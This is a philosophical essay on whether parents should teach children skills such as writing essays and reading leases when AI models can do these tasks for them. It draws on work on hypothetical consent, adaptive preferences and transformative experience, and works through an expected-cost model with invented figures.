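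Enoch gives two reasons to doubt that the patient's imagined agreement makes her treatment permissible. First, a power has an effect only when someone exercises it, and she hasn't exercised her power to agree. Water that would have been there in other circumstances doesn't relieve a thirsty person. Second, she would have agreed for a reason, such as wanting to live. If the treatment is permissible because she would have agreed, and she would have agreed because she wants to live, then it is permissible because she wants to live, and her agreement adds nothing. The same applies to the granddaughter. If she would have chosen to learn to read a lease because it protects tenants, her parents could have taught her for that reason alone.

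Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can still matter. He compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a blood transfusion, a man because he is afraid of needles and a woman because she is a Christian Scientist. Treating the woman seems worse. The man may wish he were rid of his fear, but she identifies with her faith, so treating her would go against something central to who she is. Enoch concludes that what people would have said can help others avoid alienating them from their deep commitments, but it can't replace *sovereignty*, which is having the final say oneself.

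This defense doesn't help much with small children. A four-year-old has no deep commitments about reading or self-reliance for her parents to respect or violate. She will form them later, partly through the upbringing that her parents are trying to justify. So anyone who asks what she would have chosen has to specify which version of her is choosing.

| Who chooses | Her likely answer | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
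|---|---|---|
| The child now | A free evening | She can't weigh up the next twenty years |
| The adult raised with AI | She is content as she is | She has never had the skill |
| The adult raised without it | She is glad she learned | She has built her life around the skill |
| Someone who knows both lives | Unknown | Nobody has grown up twice |

### You'll be glad I did it

Parents often appeal to one of the adults in the table, as when a father tells his son that he will be grateful for the piano lessons one day. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended this kind of reasoning, and described parents' control over a child as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of it. Howard (2015) objects in *Transforming Others* that the parents' choice also shapes the person who will decide whether they won the wager.

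Howard illustrates this with a story the journalist A. J. Liebling told about an old clown from a famous French circus family. The clown said on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The father, a clown himself, might have predicted that his son would approve, but hardly anyone would say that this made it right to break the boy's legs.

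John Rawls, the political philosopher, considered a similar case, in which a psychiatrist uses shock treatment to change a patient's beliefs. He argued that the patient's later endorsement of the new beliefs and the treatment is irrelevant. Howard thinks this goes too far. Everyone's values have causes, and any education changes what a child cares about. A woman who loves the piano may have excellent reasons for loving it, even though she would never have had them without lessons.

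Howard's own proposal is to predict how the child would feel about each possible upbringing and ask whether that feeling would be reasonable. If the father breaks his son's legs, the son may be glad only because he has made the best of the few careers left to him. If the father doesn't, the son will also be glad, and nobody will have reason to doubt that his gladness is reasonable, so the father shouldn't break his legs. But the method doesn't always give an answer. Howard considers a hearing mother who has to decide whether her deaf baby should have cochlear implants, devices that let many deaf people perceive speech. She can expect her son to be glad, and for that to be reasonable, whether he grows up with the implants or as a member of the Deaf community, so she has to decide on other grounds.

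The parents of a child with an AI assistant are in much the same position. If the assistant writes her essays, she will probably grow up glad of the afternoons she didn't spend on them, and if her parents make her write them herself, she will probably be glad that she can. Each upbringing tends to produce an adult who approves of it. To choose between them, the parents would have to know whether something is wrong with the contentment of the adult who skipped the essays.

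### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster calls such wants *adaptive preferences*, because people have adjusted them to what they can get. He used the fox against the view that a society does well when it satisfies people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, yet that view implies that keeping them from him does him no harm.

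The granddaughter isn't quite like the fox, because she never wanted to read leases. The philosopher Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, finds Elster's account too narrow for this reason and prefers the economist Amartya Sen's, which includes people who have gone without something all their lives. Sen's best-known evidence is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 45.6% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said their health was "ill" or "indifferent", although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care.

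Nussbaum also thinks that much adaptation is healthy. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and she herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. So adaptation alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. She argues that distinguishing the widows' case from hers requires a theory of which goods people have a right to. Breakey points out in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few philosophers want to dismiss adaptive preferences altogether.

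It is hard to say which of these cases the granddaughter resembles. Her parents didn't deprive her of a good the way poverty deprives people of clean water. Her options have shrunk only if we count what she can do without her assistant. So anyone who calls her contentment adaptive is assuming that unaided ability matters, which is what is in dispute.

One could reply, with Nussbaum, that some abilities are central to any human life, including thinking critically about one's own plans. Following an argument seems central in this way, but laying out a formal letter much less so. But the case for teaching then rests on how important the ability is and, as in Enoch's second objection, no longer on what the girl would have chosen.

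### What *Never Let Me Go* can prove

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell made a similar point about approval with *Never Let Me Go*, the novel about clones who accept that they exist to supply organs. The novel is a good counterexample to the claim that an upbringing must be fine if the adults it produces are content, but it doesn't show that growing up with AI is bad. Readers can see that dying young to supply organs is an evil, whatever the clones think about it. A woman who lives to ninety in comfort and never learns to write an essay has suffered no such obvious harm, so Russell needs a separate argument that her life is missing something important.

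Russell's point that people get their idea of a fulfilling life from their culture also applies to his own side. Someone who thinks a life without hard study is diminished probably learned to admire study from the people he grew up among, just as a child raised with AI learns her idea of a fulfilling life from her own upbringing.

### Asking someone who knows both lives

The obvious solution is to ask people who have tried both. Nussbaum attributes this test to John Stuart Mill, who thought it significant that people who have known both liberty and its absence prefer liberty. She found something similar in villages in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, where women were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government program arrived, they apparently didn't think of their condition as bad. Afterwards they protested to the local authorities for water, electricity and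 a health visitor, and they didn't want to go back to how they had lived before.

Nobody can do quite the same for an AI childhood. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences can't be judged in advance. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that a person who goes through one learns what it is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and that her central preferences and goals also change. Paul's most famous example is becoming a vampire. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, Paul argues that a rational choice requires knowing how much one would value life as a vampire, and that one can't know this without knowing what it is like, which only vampires do. Even if all the vampires say they love it, they may do so because becoming vampires changed their preferences.

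In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had. Someone who has never been a parent can learn a good deal about it by talking to parents and watching them. Howard recommends the same to the deaf baby's mother, who can't imagine her son's life from the inside but can ask deaf adults about theirs.

This is a sensible answer for implants and parenthood, but the first children to grow up with chatbots are still children, so no one can yet look back on a childhood with AI. By the time a whole generation can describe growing up with capable AI, their parents will have made the decision.

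Two existing groups come close to knowing both lives, and they might give different answers. People who learn to read at forty can compare life before and after, and most are probably glad they learned, but they live in a world where being unable to read causes trouble every day. The second group includes the granddaughter's father, who learned to write letters, then handed them to an assistant, and seems to prefer it. By Mill's test, his preference would count in favor of dependence, at least for letters.

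The father's preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose to stop writing, not to have never learned. He still recognizes a bad argument, and he might be horrified to lose that ability too. Researchers could ask people like him whether they would give up having learned a skill to get back the time it took. Many might say yes for long division, but almost nobody would for reading. Their answers would be useful, although they too would come from people whose schooling taught them what to value.

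### Averaging the possible adults

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, accepts that no single version of a person has the right values for a decision that will change them. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between training for the police and a job in conservation. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, but police work would leave her too little room for self-direction. People's values tend to drift toward those of their workplace, so if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more. The job will then suit her slightly better than conservation would now.

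Pettigrew's solution is to take the values of all of Aneri's selves into account. In a later post about the book, Pettigrew says he treats himself as a collective of different selves with different values. A decision should then reflect an average of their values, giving some selves more weight than others.

This works better for Aneri than for a baby. Aneri has present values to put into the average, and they limit how far she can drift. A baby has almost no present values, so nearly all the weight goes to the adults she might become, and her parents will decide which of them she becomes.

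The parents might try to compare the adults their daughter could become. Suppose she would rate her life 8 out of 10 if raised with AI, and 7 if raised to do things herself. The 7 could still describe the better life, because the woman who gives it may have higher standards. Pettigrew spends a chapter on whether such scores can be compared at all, and Howard refuses to rely on how glad each adult would be. Their caution is justified, because if the highest score decided the matter, the best upbringing would be the one that made people easiest to please.

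### Children who would not otherwise exist

Howard's mother and the granddaughter's parents are choosing for a child who already exists. Claims about later generations face a different difficulty, the *non-identity problem*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Pettigrew's version, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, but she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm.

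Most people think Deborah should wait. But if she doesn't, it is hard to say whom she has wronged. Her daughter can't complain that she would have been healthier if Deborah had waited, because then she wouldn't have been born. As long as her life is worth living, the decision hasn't made her worse off.

This does not excuse the parents of a child who is already alive. The ten-year-old with the essay about zoos will be the same human being whether or not her assistant writes it. Learning to write would make her "a different person" only in the sense that her character would be different, and she can still say that her life could have gone better. If parents could escape blame by pointing out that a different upbringing would have changed their child's character, nobody could ever wrong a child by bringing her up badly.

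The problem does arise for people born in 200 years. If a society hands most of its teaching to AI, people will take different jobs, move to different towns, and meet different partners. Even couples who would have met anyway will have children at different times. After several generations, almost nobody alive would have existed if the society had kept teaching in the old way. Such a person can't truthfully say that she would have chosen to grow up in the other society, because she would never have existed there.

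Parfit's own view was that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This explains why Deborah should wait, and it could explain why a society shouldn't leave its descendants helpless. But applying it to skills requires saying that life without certain skills is worse, which brings back the disagreement about what matters.

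Parents can avoid much of the difficulty by taking one generation at a time. They owe an education to the children they have, and those children will owe one to their own when they grow up. At each step, a living child could learn and could be worse off for not learning. The argument fails only where the wrong consists entirely in what happens to strangers centuries later.

### The value of keeping an option

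If nobody can say which adult's opinion should count, parents might try to avoid relying on any of them by treating a skill as an option that the child may or may not use. Teaching it takes some of her time now, but if she wants the skill later, she won't have to learn it as an adult or do without it.

Let c be the cost of teaching the skill in childhood, p the chance that she will want it later, L the cost of learning it late, and W the cost of going without. If she wants the skill and doesn't have it, she will choose the cheaper of the last two. Teaching is therefore worthwhile if

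c < p × min(L, W)

Suppose a child needs 200 hours to learn to read and argue about contracts, and there is a 30% chance she will want this skill as an adult. Learning it as an adult would take 1,000 hours, and going without it would be as bad for her as losing 1,500 hours. She would therefore choose to learn it, and the expected loss from not teaching her as a child is 30% of 1,000 hours, or 300 hours. That is more than the 200 hours she needs to learn it now, so her parents should teach her.

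If AI tutors halve the time an adult needs, to 500 hours, the expected time falls to 150 hours, and her parents should let her skip it. The next table shows how the answer changes with other invented figures, with the chance kept at 30%.

| Situation | Teaching now | Learning late | Going without | Expected cost of not teaching | Teach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 300 | Yes |
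| AI halves the cost of learning late | 200 | 500 | 1,500 | 150 | No |
| AI halves the cost of learning at any age | 100 | 500 | 1,500 | 150 | Yes |
| AI makes it easier to go without | 200 | 1,000 | 400 | 120 | No |
| Adults can't learn the skill | 200 | Impossible | 1,500 | 450 | Yes |

Better tutors favor waiting only if they help adults more than children, and a tutor that halves the effort for one group will probably reduce it for the other too. The fourth row is the more serious challenge in a world with aligned AI. If an assistant handles her contracts so well that she hardly needs to understand them, it doesn't matter how hard the skill is to learn at forty.

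The formula leaves out several things parents would want to consider. It counts an hour of childhood and an hour of adult life as equal, though an adult with a job and a baby may find an hour much harder to spare. It also omits whether the child enjoys the lessons, and it assumes she keeps the skill. If she stopped using it and needed 200 hours to relearn it at thirty, the childhood lessons would save her 800 hours, not 1,000. The expected saving would then be 240 hours, so teaching her would still be barely worthwhile in the starting case.

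The formula undervalues skills that support other skills, because her parents would have to add up what she might save on each later skill. Reading passes this test easily. For most other skills the answer depends on the figures, which gives parents a way to decide what to leave out that a general duty to keep a child's future open does not. Teaching her thirty skills at 200 hours each would take about six school years.

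### Why the 30% isn't a fact about the child

Researchers could measure the time and effort a child puts into learning a skill. The chance that she will want the skill is harder to measure, because it depends on how her parents bring her up.

Suppose a girl who has always had an assistant has a 5% chance of ever wanting to deal with a contract herself. The expected loss from not teaching her is 5% of 1,000 hours, or 50 hours, so the 200 hours of lessons would be a waste. Suppose also that a girl who has learned the skill, and has grown up among people who use it, has a 60% chance of valuing it. The option is then worth 600 hours, which easily justifies the lessons. The calculation was meant to avoid circularity, but it is still circular, because teaching her changes the probability it relies on, and her later preferences are likely to support whichever choice her parents made.

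Strictly speaking, the first figure belongs in the formula, which measures what an untaught child will miss. But then parents could justify withholding almost anything, as long as doing so also kept the child from wanting it. The guardians in *Never Let Me Go* could use the same calculation to show that there was no point in preparing the clones for old age.

Parents can make the figure depend less on their own influence by asking how likely events are to give her a use for the skill, whatever she wants. She might have to deal with a contract while her assistant is unavailable, or decide between two assistants that give her opposite advice. Such events don't depend on whether her parents taught her to like contracts. With the starting values, teaching is worthwhile if the chance of such events is above 20%. In a world with very reliable AI, the chance could well be lower for many skills,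 and parents using this more neutral test would then decide against teaching them.

They could also let her try the skill before deciding about the rest. If she spends 20 hours arguing over simple agreements with a tutor and hates it, they have learned something about her without taking up much of her time. This suits skills like the piano or programming better than reading, which can take months to become rewarding, so a child who gives it up after 20 hours hasn't made an informed choice.

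Parents have another reason to lean toward teaching when the figures are close. A woman who learned to write can hand her letters to an assistant at any time, and will know roughly what she is giving up. A woman who never learned can't make that comparison, so her parents can learn very little from her contentment about whether they chose well. The first woman can disagree with her parents from experience, though teaching doesn't make her impartial. With the starting figures, unnecessary lessons waste at most 200 hours.

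### Reasons that don't depend on her choice

Some reasons for teaching a skill, such as dignity, would hold even if the child never came to want it. A person who can't follow the reasons for a decision about her own life has to accept it on trust, even if it is a good decision, and it seems somewhat demeaning to bring up a healthy child to live like that. This argument has some force, but many people with severe intellectual disabilities can't follow such reasons, and they have as much dignity as anyone else. So dignity can't depend on having the skill. At most, it gives adults a duty not to withhold an ability that a child could easily acquire.

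Self-government is a stronger ground because it concerns other people. When the granddaughter votes or sits on a jury, she helps decide what happens to her neighbors. They have an interest in whether she can weigh evidence and notice when someone is misleading her, even if she is content without those abilities. Nussbaum warns that tradition and intimidation can weaken even people's preference for basic liberties, so a democracy can't rely on citizens to want what protects it. She also cites Rawls's point that institutions largely shape the kind of people their members want to be. If a government stopped teaching children to argue, it might soon have voters who saw no reason to bring the teaching back.

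A good assistant might make a child a better voter when she grows up. It could explain a budget, find the flaw in a speech, and present the other side more fairly than her friends would. But she would still have to decide what she cares about and whether the assistant has persuaded her. If only a few people could make those judgments for themselves, they would in practice govern the rest. Self-government is therefore a reason to teach every child to follow and question an argument, but only a weak reason to teach long division.

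The remaining reason to learn is a duty to later generations. The formula counts only what the girl herself would save, but if she learns, she may also teach her children, or at least show them that people like them can do such things. This adds little for a skill that AI can teach anyone who asks, and more for one that people tend to take up only when they see someone they love using it. The non-identity problem doesn't cancel the duty, since she can keep a skill available for whoever comes next without knowing who they will be. But a few thousand enthusiasts could keep most skills available, so the duty falls on society as a whole and rarely obliges any particular child to learn.
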